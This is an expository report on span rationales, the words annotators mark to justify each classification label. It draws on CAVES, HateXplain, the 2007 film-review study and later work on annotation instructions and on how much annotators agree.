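# Span-level explanations for classification labels: marking the words that justify each label

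## What a span rationale is

A span rationale is the set of words in a text that a person has marked as the reason for giving the text a particular label. Someone who labels an email as spam might mark "claim your prize". Someone who labels a film review as negative might mark "miserable pacing" and, three paragraphs later, "don't go see this movie". A span is an unbroken stretch of words, so the film review's rationale has two spans.

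### Labels and tokens

The labels come from text classification, which *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines as assigning a label or category to a text. For example, sentiment analysis labels reviews as positive or negative. Hand-written rules for this tend to break when the data change, so most classifiers learn from a training set of texts that people have already labelled. The training set is a list of pairs (x, y), where x is a text and y is its correct class. These pairs don't record which part of x led the person to choose y. A rationale adds this information as a third member, r, which is a subset of the words in x.

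In a single-label task, every text gets exactly one label. For example, each of the 19,229 social media posts in HateXplain is labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. In a multi-label task, a text can have several labels, so y becomes a row of yes-or-no answers, one for each class. A tweet can complain both that a vaccine is untested and that it causes blood clots, and a classifier that could choose only one label would miss one of these complaints.

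People mark words, but models work on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give two reasons for this in *Words and Tokens*. First, Chinese, Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, so it is unclear what counts as a word. Second, larger collections of text keep adding new words, so a model limited to whole words would keep encountering ones it had never seen. Pieces solve the second problem because a model can combine familiar pieces into an unfamiliar word.

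Someone has to translate the annotator's marks into tokens. The usual result is a rationale mask, which *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes as a row of 1s and 0s alongside the tokenised text, with a 1 for each token in the rationale and a 0 for every other token. If the software splits a marked word into three tokens, that word would normally get three 1s. Even the number of words in a sentence depends partly on convention. Jurafsky and Martin's sample sentence about a picnic has 16 words, or 18 if you count punctuation.

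### Nine words with two labels

The example throughout is the tweet "I wont take a Russian nor a Trump vaccine" (the missing apostrophe is the tweeter's). *MuLX-QA* (Poddar, Mukherjee and colleagues) prints it to show the training data for a model that predicts labels together with their rationales. The tweet comes from CAVES, a dataset of tweets about COVID vaccines in which annotators marked a separate rationale for every label (Poddar, Samad and colleagues, 2022).

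The tweet has two labels. Political covers the worry that governments or politicians are pushing their own agenda through the vaccines. Country covers objections to a vaccine because of where it was developed or made. The words marked for Political are "Trump vaccine", and the word marked for Country is "Russian". The table shows each rationale as a mask over the numbered words, treating each word as one token for simplicity.

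| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | I | wont | take | a | Russian | nor | a | Trump | vaccine |
| Political | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Country | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Country, second annotator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is invented. Later sections also consider an annotator who marks "Russian ... vaccine" (words 5 and 9) for Country. This is reasonable, because the tweeter is refusing both a Russian vaccine and a Trump vaccine but writes "vaccine" only once, at the end. For the Country rationale to make sense by itself, the annotator has to include "vaccine" and skip "nor a Trump".

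That small change makes the second annotator's rationale non-contiguous, with three unmarked words between its two spans. It also makes the rationale overlap the one for Political, since both now include word 9. In the published marks, each rationale is a single span and the two don't overlap. A file format or model that can represent the published marks may not be able to represent the second annotator's version.

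### Marked words and written explanations

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of datasets that contain human justifications, sorts these justifications into three types. The first type, which includes span rationales, consists of parts of the input itself (words, phrases or sentences). The second is free text, in which annotators are not limited to the words of the input. The third is structured explanations, which are written under constraints, for example as a chain of facts that leads step by step to an answer.

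Their example shows what free text can add. The task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The first describes a white race dog running on a track, the second has the dog running around his yard, and the label is "contradiction". An annotator can mark words in the two sentences, but the free-text explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", is a fact about the world that neither sentence contains. The vaccine tweet has a milder form of the same gap. "Trump vaccine" shows the grounds for Political, but the reader has to infer a suspicion about the politician's motives from his name.

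Some labels are justified by what a text leaves out, so there are no words to mark. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of comments that contain no personal attack, where the label is justified by the absence of offensive content. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes an annotator who judges a statement "neutral" because the evidence does not settle a girl's age. Likewise, tweets labeled None (no specific reason for opposing vaccines) in CAVES and posts labeled "normal" in HateXplain have no marked words.

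The main argument for marked words over free text is that a program can check them. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues asked online workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and to support each judgment with an excerpt from the page. Software can confirm that the excerpt occurs on the page and measure how much two workers' excerpts overlap. In their view, free-form answers bring in many spurious responses that are hard to check and often give no reason for the label. However, an excerpt cannot convey a worker's full train of thought, and pages made up mostly of images often had nothing suitable to copy. Workers could then type a fixed phrase instead, and did so in roughly 10% of cases.

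In this report, a rationale is always a set of marked words, but terms vary across the literature. Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer "highlight", following an argument that "rationale" suggests human-like intent and so misleads when a machine marks the words. Fact-checking researchers call the same thing "evidence". By contrast, *In the Eye of the Beholder* uses "rationale" to mean the consideration behind a written explanation, so two explanations share a rationale if they make the same point in different words.

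### The film reviews of 2007

The practice of asking annotators for such marks goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They were concerned with the expense of annotation, since classifiers need many examples labelled by people and each label carries very little information. In their experiment, they represented each film review as 17,744 numbers, one for every word or punctuation mark that occurred at least four times in the collection, but the annotator's label was a single bit, positive or negative. The learning algorithm has to work out from many such labels which words were responsible, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

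The annotator already has much of the answer. She cannot classify a review without noticing some reasons along the way, so Zaidan and colleagues proposed that she mark them while she is there. They took an existing collection of 2,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative, and one of the three researchers went through 1,800 of them putting the telling phrases in bold type. For a positive review these were the words that would tell someone to see the film, such as "the romance was enchanting". The reviews averaged 8.55 marked phrases each. (Zaidan and colleagues call each phrase a rationale. In the terms used here, each review has one rationale made of eight or nine spans.)

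Marking the phrases that justify a label adds time to classification. Four people, two paid students and two who co-wrote the paper, worked through 150 reviews. They only chose the class for 50, marked phrases supporting a given class for another 50, and did both for the other 50. Three of the four took roughly twice as long to do both as to choose the class alone. The fourth, who had been the fastest at plain classification, took about four and a half times as long. All four finished the combined job in less time than the two separate jobs added together, which fits the idea that people already look for reasons when they classify a text.

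When two of the study's authors marked the same reviews, four phrases that one had marked as support for a positive verdict overlapped with phrases that the other had marked as support for a negative one. One of them begins "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together", which contains both criticism and praise. A marked phrase is evidence *for* a particular label, and it may be impossible to tell which one unless the label is attached.

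With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, using a method that compares each review with copies from which a marked phrase has been deleted. It is less clear whether marking the phrases was worth the annotator's time. Training on 800 reviews, all with rationales, gave 89.3%, while 1,600 reviews without rationales gave 88.5%. If marking doubles the time per review, the two sets take about the same time to make, and the smaller one gives slightly higher accuracy. But the gap is under one percentage point on a test set of 200 reviews, and Zaidan and colleagues concede that they had not shown rationales to be a significantly better use of annotators' time than labeling more reviews. The stronger evidence comes from the largest training sets, where adding reviews had almost stopped helping but adding rationales still improved accuracy.

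### What people use rationales for

Others took up the idea slowly at first, then quickly. By 2021 Wiegreffe and Marasović could list 65 datasets with human justifications, most of them only a year or two old: 24 with marked parts of the input, 27 with free text and 14 with structured explanations. (Three of the datasets have both marks and free text, so they are counted twice.) Datasets with marked input have three main uses. The first is training, as in 2007. A recent example is *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025), which added 99,125 rationales from 89,718 cancer pathology reports to a training set as separate examples. Rationales can also be used to train models to produce their own. The second use is checking a model's rationales against human ones, which measures plausibility (how well they match what people mark) but not faithfulness (how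 well they reflect what drove the prediction). The film reviews are still used for this. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) tests its models on them, using a fuller set of marks that other researchers later made for the test reviews. The third use is improving the labels themselves.

That last use is the least obvious, and the evidence for it comes from the web-page study by Kutlu and colleagues. Measured against expert judgments, single workers were right 65% of the time when they gave only a label and 80% of the time when they also had to paste in an excerpt, even though the researchers ignored the excerpts when scoring the labels. They argue that having to produce a supporting passage makes people think before they click, and makes a careless guess about as much work as an honest answer. The excerpts themselves became useful when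 a second worker saw the first one's label and excerpt and could confirm or change the label, which raised accuracy to 85%.

Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took only slightly longer with an excerpt, averaging 29 seconds instead of 27. Some of the gain may still come from differences in who did the work. Both versions paid the same, and Kutlu and colleagues note that workers who expected the excerpt task to be slower could have avoided or abandoned it.

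## Why record a rationale for each label

When a text has several labels, the reasons for them are usually in different parts of the text. While choosing the classes for CAVES, Poddar and colleagues read random samples of tweets and kept finding some that raised more than one concern. They argue that if different parts of a tweet explain different labels, a classifier meant to give reasons has to learn which part goes with which label. A single set of marked words per tweet would not show this, so they had annotators mark the words for each label separately.

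### What merging loses

Pooling the words marked for different labels into one mask loses the record of which words justify which label. In the tweet "I wont take a Russian nor a Trump vaccine", "Trump vaccine" is marked for Political and "Russian" for Country. Pooling keeps both labels and every word marked for either one, giving the mask 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1, but it doesn't keep the links between them. Each of the three marked words could support Political, Country or both, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible assignments. Two of these leave a label with no words, so 25 remain.

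| Separate marks | Political | Country | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Trump vaccine | Russian | Russian, Trump, vaccine |
| Second annotator (invented) | Trump vaccine | Russian ... vaccine | Russian, Trump, vaccine |
| Swapped (invented) | Russian | Trump vaccine | Russian, Trump, vaccine |

In the second row, the annotator used "vaccine" to complete the Country rationale. In the third row, the rationales are swapped. After pooling, all three records are identical.

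When the words marked for several labels are merged, a reader can usually tell by common sense which words go with which label, and a program can sometimes do it with word counts. Poddar and colleagues list some of the words that annotators marked most often for each class. "Russian" is only on the Country list, and "trump" is only on the Political list. But "chip" is on the lists for both Conspiracy and Ingredients, and "pfizer" is on four (Ineffective, Pharma, Political and Side-effect), so someone has to ask the annotator which label such words were marked for.

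Separate marks also make it possible to drop a label later. Four annotators labelled each CAVES tweet, and Poddar and colleagues kept only the labels that at least two of them had chosen, because some of the labels with a single vote seemed to reflect the annotator's own opinions. Going by their approximate counts, this removed something like 5,000 labels out of 17,000. When a label went, its marked words could go with it. With pooled marks, those words would have stayed in the rationale and looked like support for the labels that survived. (This is not an argument that Poddar and colleagues make themselves.)

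There is some evidence that the distinction between one rationale per text and one per label matters for models too. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* compares models on the 2007 film reviews, which have one label each, and on abstracts of papers on invasion biology, some of which address more than one of ten hypotheses. The score measures how well a model ranks the words people marked above the others, and a perfect score is 1. On the abstracts, four earlier models that pick one rationale regardless of class scored between 0.26 and 0.29, little better than the 0.22 for random scores. CAR, an earlier model that picks a rationale for each class, scored 0.31. On the film reviews, the four scored between 0.46 and 0.52, and CAR scored 0.38. The abstracts are a harder task, which probably lowers every model's score but doesn't obviously explain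 why the ranking reversed.

### HateXplain: several targets, one rationale

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a useful contrast because it records rationales for a post's class but not for the communities the post targets, and a post can target several. Three crowd workers looked at each post, which came from Twitter or Gab, a smaller social network. Each worker chose one of three classes and selected the targeted communities, such as women, refugees or Jewish people. If the majority chose hate speech or offensive, workers then marked the words that justified that class. A target community counts if at least two of the three workers selected it.

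Each post has only one class, so one rationale is enough for it. A post can have several targets, but nobody marked words for them. Mathew and colleagues print one post labeled hate speech with two targets, Women and African, and its record doesn't link any word to either target. Separate marks might not have added much here, since the post opens with a slur for a Black woman, a single word that refers to both targets.

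According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hatexplain*, the files keep each worker's class and list of targets, along with a separate mask for each rationale. A researcher can still count how many people marked a given word, recompute the class with a different voting rule, or pick out the posts where all three workers named the same single target. In those posts, the marked words are a fair guess at the words that justify the target label, but only a guess, because the workers were justifying "offensive" and may have marked swear words that have nothing to do with the community.

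Readers cannot recover the reason for just one of two targets, or the reasons of a worker who was outvoted. The card's sample entry has two votes for hate speech and one for offensive. The rationales are in a separate list without annotator numbers, and Mathew and colleagues note that they could not always get the original annotator to do the marking. They also asked for words that justified the final class, so if the worker who voted "offensive" marked any words, she marked them for a class she had not chosen.

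When annotators vote on the label before marking words, nobody marks words for a label that loses. However, the marked words may not reflect why any of the annotators chose the winning label.

### Checking and contesting one label

Being able to check labels one at a time matters most when there are many of them. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) analysed MDACE, a set of hospital records in which professional medical coders marked the evidence for each billing code. The codes stand for diagnoses and procedures and determine how much the hospital gets paid, so an auditor may well want to check a particular one. The records average about 2,000 words. One team of coders, which marked all the evidence it found, averaged 31.4 labels per record and about two tokens per piece of evidence. If those marks were pooled, an auditor checking the code for high blood pressure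 would have to look through some sixty words scattered over several pages, with no indication of which ones were meant to support it.

Recording evidence separately for each label also makes bad evidence visible. Beckh and colleagues describe a record saying that the patient smoked a pack a day for seven years "in the distant past". Only the words "in the distant past" are marked as evidence for the code for past nicotine dependence. Those words do not mention smoking, and a checker can see the problem only because the code is attached to them. Beckh and colleagues suspect that either the record lacks a link to another marked phrase for the same code, or the coder marked too little.

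Poddar and colleagues argue in the MuLX-QA paper that a platform should be able to show which words led it to flag a post if the post's author challenges the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to send the user a statement of reasons. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this statement must include, among other things, the grounds for the decision and the facts behind it. The FAQ does not mention marked words, but if a post has two labels and its author disputes only one, the platform needs the words that justify that label.

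The words that justify each label can also need different replies. One CAVES tweet has the labels Conspiracy, Ingredients and Ineffective. It begins "Good only to implant their chips" and ends "study says jab ineffective against local variant". A health authority could look up the study and respond to it, while the part about chips needs a different answer, if any. Poddar and colleagues make the same point about posts that mix a genuine concern with a conspiracy theory.

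Human moderators handle many of these appeals. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested what kind of explanation helps moderators judge posts. They had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with words tagged by their role in the violation. For example, in the post "immigrants are parasites", "immigrants" is tagged *target* and *protected characteristic*, and "are parasites" is tagged *dehumanising comparison*.

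Tagged words saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, with no loss of accuracy. The policy rule made no difference. This is encouraging for marks that record what they are for, but no moderator saw highlighted words without tags, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tags rather than the highlighting. The explanations were also better than a model could have supplied. Calabrese and colleagues took them from human annotations and deliberately attached wrong ones to 10% of the posts. The best available model scored only about 53% on producing such explanations.

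A model can also get a label right for the wrong reason. Suppose a model correctly labels the vaccine tweet Political and Country, but gives "Russian" as the reason for Political and "Trump vaccine" as the reason for Country, as in the last row of the table above. A common way to compare two rationales is intersection over union (IoU), the number of words they share divided by the number of words in at least one of them. If we pool the words across both labels, the model's rationale and the human rationale contain the same three words, so the IoU is 1. If we compare the rationales label by label, they share no words, so the IoU is 0 for both labels.

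### Words that count against a label

The marks in CAVES record only the words that support a label, not words that made the annotator hesitate to apply it. When labels exclude each other, evidence for one is also evidence against the others. In CAVES, for example, None never appears with another label, so "Russian" is evidence for Country and therefore against None. But in general, knowing which words support one label and count against another requires a plus or minus sign for each word under each label.

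*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) proposes a method, FLEX, that produces signed lists of this kind for a whole dataset instead of a single text. FLEX needs only the examples, written as rows of numbers, and the labels the classifier gave them, so it can be used without looking inside the classifier. For emails, each number records whether a particular word occurs. For each label, FLEX takes the average of every feature among the examples that got the label and subtracts the average among those that did not. It then adjusts these differences for how much the features vary individually and together. The weights for label *j* are (S + γI)⁻¹Δⱼ, where Δⱼ holds the differences, S is the estimate of how the features vary, I is the identity matrix and γ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable.

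A feature with a positive weight counts towards the label and one with a negative weight counts against it, as long as a statistical test finds a significant difference between the two groups. Each label has its own lists of features for and against it, so the same word can count towards one label and against another. White pools only the estimate of variation, S, across labels. On four of the five datasets, this worked better than a separate estimate for each label, especially when there were many labels and few examples of each.

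The five datasets cover genes, music, images and emails, and White ran six kinds of classifier on each. FLEX reproduced the classifiers' predictions well, scoring at least 0.90 in all 30 combinations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, White fitted and scored FLEX on the same examples, so the scores are higher than they would be on new ones.

Two classifiers disagreed on average on 0.4% to 10.7% of predictions, depending on the dataset, yet they often relied on different features. For one label in a collection of Enron emails, three different kinds of classifier all ranked the same word first, but for another label, the top 20 words of two classifiers did not overlap. Classifiers tended to rely on similar features when FLEX put much of a label's weight on one feature, but this relationship was statistically significant on only two of the five datasets.

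White describes the labels without a dominant feature as right labels reached through wrong reasons. That seems too strong, because two classifiers that use different words may both be using sensible ones, and White had no human marks to compare them with. Rationales for each label would allow that comparison for text, although annotators would also have to mark the words that count against a label before anyone could check the negative lists.

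### When one rationale is enough

Pooling makes most sense when the labels exclude each other, as with film reviews or the class in HateXplain, because each text then has only one label to justify. Even then, separate evidence for each label can be useful when a text has traits of several classes or the model is unsure, and *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction (2020)* describes a model that can generate evidence for every possible label, including ones it did not choose. With a mixed review, for instance, a reader might want to see both the praise and the criticism before accepting the label. Human annotators would have to justify labels they had rejected to provide the same evidence.

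Separate rationales are also less useful when the same words justify two labels. Conspiracy and Ingredients often occur together in CAVES, and a single phrase in a tweet about microchips in the vaccine could justify both. Marking that phrase once for each label would only confirm that it justifies both.

Marking phrases roughly doubled the time per text for most annotators in the 2007 film review study, but keeping a separate rationale for each label adds little time. In CAVES, 1,716 tweets have two labels and 269 have three, so only 1,985 of the 9,921 tweets (20%) have more than one. For the rest, a per-label rationale is the same as a pooled one. Excluding tweets labelled None, which have no marks, the final dataset needs 11,546 separate rationales, 24% more than the 9,292 that pooling would need. The extra work is probably less than 24%, because an annotator who pools still has to find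 the words for every label. The annotators did mark more than the final dataset contains, since they also justified labels that the vote later removed.

The benefit is limited to the same fifth of the tweets. It is also unclear whether the marks improve the labels. In Poddar and colleagues' tests on CAVES, a model trained only on labels classified tweets about as well as models also trained on rationales. Someone who only wants more accurate labels therefore has little reason to pay for separate rationales.

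Marking a separate rationale for each label is worth the extra work when people will check, contest or act on individual labels, and more so as the number of labels per text grows. Hospital billing is a clear case. CAVES is a closer call because most of its tweets gain nothing from separate marks, but I expect the extra marking to take little work compared with collecting the labels. Anyone can also merge separate marks later, while separating pooled marks requires guesswork or annotating the texts again.

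## How annotators are asked to mark the words

CAVES annotators read a tweet, chose its labels from a list of 12, and then marked the words that justified each label. Before that, Poddar and colleagues had to make several decisions, starting with which tweets to show the annotators.

### Making CAVES

They collected about 100 million tweets about vaccines, posted between January 2020 and October 2021. A classifier from their earlier work estimated how likely each tweet was to oppose vaccines, and they kept those with a probability of at least 80%. After deleting near-copies, they had about 6.5 million tweets and sampled from these at random. Annotators later rejected only 226 of 11,000 tweets as not hesitant about vaccines. The filter probably favours tweets that state their opposition plainly, which are easier to mark.

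The labels came from earlier studies of vaccine hesitancy, which divided the same worries differently. One study, for example, listed fear for one's health, allergic reactions and fear of death separately, which CAVES combines as Side-effect. Two of the researchers compared the lists and read a random sample of 500 tweets in three rounds, discussing the classes after each. They ended up with 11 concerns plus None. The tweet counts below add up to more than 9,921 because some tweets have several labels.

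| Label | Concern | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Side-effect | Side effects, including deaths | 3,805 |
| Ineffective | Vaccines that don't work well enough | 1,672 |
| Rushed | Poor testing or inaccurate data | 1,477 |
| Pharma | Drug companies and their profits | 1,273 |
| Mandatory | Compulsory vaccination | 783 |
| Unnecessary | COVID not dangerous, or other cures better | 722 |
| None | No clear reason, or one not on this list | 629 |
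| Political | Politicians pushing their own agenda | 626 |
| Conspiracy | A deeper plot, such as tracking by microchip | 487 |
| Ingredients | Contents or technology of the vaccine | 436 |
| Country | Where the vaccine was developed or made | 201 |
| Religious | Religious objections | 64 |

Poddar and colleagues hired a data annotation firm, Cogitotech, because they wanted to discuss the classes with the annotators, which would have been difficult on a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The annotators were university graduates aged 20 to 30 who knew English and Twitter well.

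The instructions asked annotators to select every label that fitted a tweet and, for each one, to mark "the specific part of the tweet that made you select that label" by choosing a few keywords or short phrases. If the tweet contained a link, annotators could open it to understand the tweet better, so the reason for a label may sometimes be on the linked page, where they could not mark it.

Annotators marked no words for the label None. That makes sense for a tweet that gives no reason for its opposition, such as the one suggesting that people be offered "a free bullet with the vaccine". But None also covers tweets whose reasons aren't on the list, and the dataset doesn't record the words that express those reasons.

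The firm started with a trial batch of 1,000 tweets, which took a week. Poddar and colleagues checked 100 of them, made a few small corrections to the labels and answered the annotators' questions about the classes. They also explained that the words marked for a label need not be adjacent. The written instruction was unclear about this because it asked for "the specific part" in one sentence and several keywords or phrases in the next. An annotator could reasonably have thought she wasn't allowed to mark "Russian ... vaccine" for Country. Poddar and colleagues don't mention a second pass over the trial tweets, so about a tenth of the data may have fewer explanations with gaps between the marked words than it should.

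The firm then annotated another 10,000 tweets. Four annotators worked independently on every tweet, including those in the trial. The job took about two months and cost about 110,000 rupees (roughly 1,500 US dollars), or about 3.4 cents each time someone read a tweet, chose its labels and marked the words. The firm charged this price, so the annotators presumably earned less.

Poddar and colleagues removed the 226 tweets that weren't hesitant, then another 853 in which no two annotators had chosen the same label, leaving 9,921. Requiring two votes for each label also cut the number of tweets with more than one label from about 5,200 to 1,985. For each remaining label, they combined the marks of everyone who had chosen it.

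Anyone can download the tweet IDs and labels from GitHub, along with written summaries of the tweets in ten of the classes. Twitter's rules did not allow the researchers to publish the tweets themselves, so they share the text and marked words on request with people who agree to use them for research.

A later competition, run in 2023 by a conference called the Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation, needed only the labels. Teams trained models on the 9,921 tweets, and the organisers tested the models on about 500 new tweets, some of them about flu and measles vaccines. *VaxiBERT* (Bithel, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry that came fourth. Its F1, a score that combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of right labels the model finds, averaged 0.67 across the classes. Bithel and colleagues credit the annotation to subject-matter specialists, but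 Poddar and colleagues describe their annotators differently.

### Questions that stand in for "why this label?"

A rationale is supposed to explain why a text has its label, but researchers rarely ask annotators that directly. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) argues that the question is too open-ended to get useful answers, so researchers ask a substitute, which Tan calls a proxy question. Proxy questions can differ a lot even for the same task.

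For film reviews, Zaidan and colleagues (2007) asked annotators to mark the phrases that mattered most in telling a reader to see the film. Tan compares this with a 2020 study by Sen and colleagues, who asked people to highlight all the words that reflect the sentiment. A remark that the lead actress won an Oscar for the role might persuade someone to see a film without expressing any sentiment, so it would fit the 2007 question better than the 2020 one. In a fact-checking project, annotators had to ask themselves whether the sentences they had selected would, on their own, give them strong reason to accept or reject the claim. Annotators can use this question to check their own marks.

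Tan also points out that a review can contain both praise and criticism, so its label often depends on one outweighing the other. Researchers usually ask only for the words that support the label, so the annotations don't show how the annotator weighed the two. This matters less for CAVES, where one concern doesn't have to outweigh another. A tweet that objects to both Russia and Trump gets a label for each.

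The CAVES instruction combines two questions. It refers first to the words that "made" an annotator select a label, which are the cause of her decision, and then to the words that "explain" it, which are a justification. The two can differ. Tan cites psychological research showing that people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate, and that people can use legitimate facts to justify a preference based on something else, such as race in college admissions. An annotator who is quick to choose Political whenever she sees Trump's name would still mark "Trump vaccine", and nobody could tell from the mark whether she had thought about the tweet.

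Tan concludes that researchers shouldn't assume human explanations are valid enough to train or judge models, partly because people can also explain labels that are wrong. I think this is a serious problem for labels that people can't reliably assign, such as whether a message will become popular. It is a smaller problem for CAVES, where the labels describe what a tweet expresses and a careful reader can check whether the marked words support them. Still, it is safer to treat the marks as words that support a label than as a record of how the annotator chose it.

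### Enough words or all of them

Zaidan and colleagues told annotators to mark enough to support the class convincingly, but not to go out of their way to mark everything. Annotators could skim sections that seemed unlikely to contain reasons, such as plot summaries. They were told that if they were going back to a paragraph to look for more, they were probably doing too much work.

This saves time, but it makes unmarked words hard to interpret. An annotator may have judged a word irrelevant, or she may have stopped looking before she reached it. A model loses points if it picks out a good reason that she skipped.

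DeYoung and colleagues faced this problem in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. To measure how much of the relevant text a model finds, they needed people to mark all of it, so they collected new, comprehensive marks for parts of some test sets. Two fluent English speakers spent an average of 5 minutes on each of 200 film reviews. The annotators in the 2007 timing study took roughly one to four minutes per review to choose the class and mark enough phrases.

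Longer texts took much more time. Medical professionals needed 31 minutes to mark one document about the evidence for a treatment, at an average cost of $13. Crowd workers spent 21 minutes on each passage of 800 to 1,500 tokens and earned $1.50 for it, a little over $4 an hour. DeYoung and colleagues say they hadn't expected the task to take so long or meant to pay so little.

Poddar and colleagues asked annotators for "a few keywords", the option that takes less work. Annotators probably skip few relevant words this way, since tweets are short and four people read each one.

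### What 332 people marked

Kutlu and colleagues, who asked crowd workers to judge the relevance of web pages, tried rationales of different lengths. Keywords gave little insight into how a worker had reached a judgment, and could have encouraged workers to call any page relevant if it contained the search terms. Without guidance, workers usually chose excerpts that were too short to be useful, so the researchers settled on two or three sentences. That length wouldn't work for tweets, because a tweet like "I wont take a Russian nor a Trump vaccine" is a single sentence, and its labels Political and Country would have identical rationales.

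Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, tested how much the wording of the instructions and the marking tool matter. They recruited 332 people online to label the same ten film reviews (2,254 words in total) as positive or negative. After labelling each review, participants marked the words that supported their label on a second screen. They could click on single words or drag across several.

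The study had three phases, each with different people. In the first phase, participants got one of six instructions:

- a neutral request for the most important words and phrases;
- the same request, limited to words that would suggest the same sentiment in other reviews;
- the neutral request with a target of 10% to 20% of the words;
- that target with a live counter on the screen;
- the wording from Zaidan and colleagues;
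- a request for "ALL" words and phrases, adapted from Sen and colleagues.

In the second phase, some participants also marked words that supported the label they had not chosen. The third phase used the 2007 wording throughout, and some participants had to click instead of drag. Half of these were asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". The results cover 18 people per condition.

| Task | Median share of words marked |
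|---|---|
| Words and phrases for the chosen label, six instructions | 8.7% to 13.4% |
| Words and phrases for the opposite label, three instructions | 3.5% to 4.8% |
| 2007 wording, dragging allowed | 14.2% |
| 2007 wording, clicking only | 5.7% |
| Clicking only, "words" instead of "words and phrases" | 4.5% |

The differences among the six instructions were not statistically significant. Even the contrast Tan emphasises, between the most important words and all of them, made little difference to how much people marked. With 18 people per instruction, the study could have missed a modest effect, especially since individuals varied widely. With the 2007 wording, a quarter of the participants in the first phase marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

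The tool made a much bigger difference. People who had to click each word marked less than half as much as people who could drag, though they could have marked every word they wanted. One review begins "This has to be the worst movie I have seen". All 54 participants in the third phase's marking conditions chose "worst", but nine of the 18 who could drag marked the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen". Three of the 18 in one click-only group did the same, as did one of the 18 in the other, which was asked for "words". Adjectives made up 17% of the words marked by people who could drag and 37% of those marked by the "words" group.

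Researchers often describe the annotation tool briefly or not at all, which makes datasets hard to compare. Poddar and colleagues print their instructions but don't say whether annotators clicked, dragged or typed, so it is hard to know how much the length of the marked spans in CAVES depends on the tweets and how much on the software.

Participants agreed almost perfectly on the labels but much less on the words. Sullivan and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha for the labels was at least 0.8 on every review, but for the words marked in support of the chosen label it averaged between 0.28 and 0.35 in the first phase. Typically, nearly everyone marked a few obvious words, and many other words were each marked by only a few people.

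The long tail matters when few people mark each text. The researchers counted how many participants marked each word under each instruction, then correlated the counts between instructions. The correlations were 0.91 to 0.95 for groups of 18, but 0.56 to 0.65 for random groups of three. In CAVES, two to four people marked the words for each label, so different annotators might have produced noticeably different marks.

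The second phase also shows that rationales for different labels can overlap when a word supports one label on its own and the opposite label as part of a phrase. Under two of the three instructions, over 70% of participants marked the same word for both sides at least once. A typical case was "not very interesting", where the whole phrase supports a negative label and "interesting" alone supports a positive one.

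The study covered one task and ten hand-picked reviews, so the exact percentages may not carry over to tweets or hospital records.

### Instructions that do change the marks

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, found that instructions had larger effects. They used 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 multiple-choice questions that require common sense, and told workers the correct answer to each in advance. Three workers marked each text under each of seven instructions.

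Four of the instructions vaguely told workers to mark "words" or "parts" that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Under these, workers marked between 29% and 38% of the words in the film sentences, with no clear pattern, and the marks were no longer when the instruction said "parts" instead of "words". Two further instructions added worked examples. Workers marked 45% of the words when the examples had long phrases marked, and 36% when the examples had only the essential words marked. The examples didn't improve agreement between workers. The seventh instruction told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer. They marked only 21% of the words, and on the film sentences they agreed with each other more than under any other instruction.

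The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Sullivan and colleagues mostly compared different ways of asking for important words, and Chiang and Lee also found that vague wordings made no consistent difference. People changed what they marked when they had a concrete test or an example to copy.

The removal test works better for short texts with a single reason for the label than for texts with several. If a tweet mentions both blood clots and deaths, deleting either one leaves the other to support Side-effect, so a strict annotator could mark neither.

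The instructions given to annotators can also change which method looks best when researchers compare human marks with a program's. Chiang and Lee tested five methods for estimating which words a trained model relied on, scoring their agreement with human marks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When annotators used the removal test, Integrated Gradients scored highest at 0.47, ahead of the simpler Gradient method at 0.42. When annotators had seen long examples instead, Gradient scored 0.41 and Integrated Gradients 0.34.

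### Whose label, and who marks

In CAVES, annotators justified labels that they had chosen themselves. Chiang and Lee instead fixed the label first and asked annotators for words that support it. This guarantees the same number of rationales for every label, but annotators who disagree with a label still have to justify it. Chiang and Lee avoided this problem by picking only texts whose answers were correct and obvious, which isn't an option for a dataset that has to include hard cases.

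Giving annotators the label in advance may not save much time either. In the 2007 timing study, it saved two of the four annotators no time, the third about a sixth of their time, and the fourth nearly 40%.

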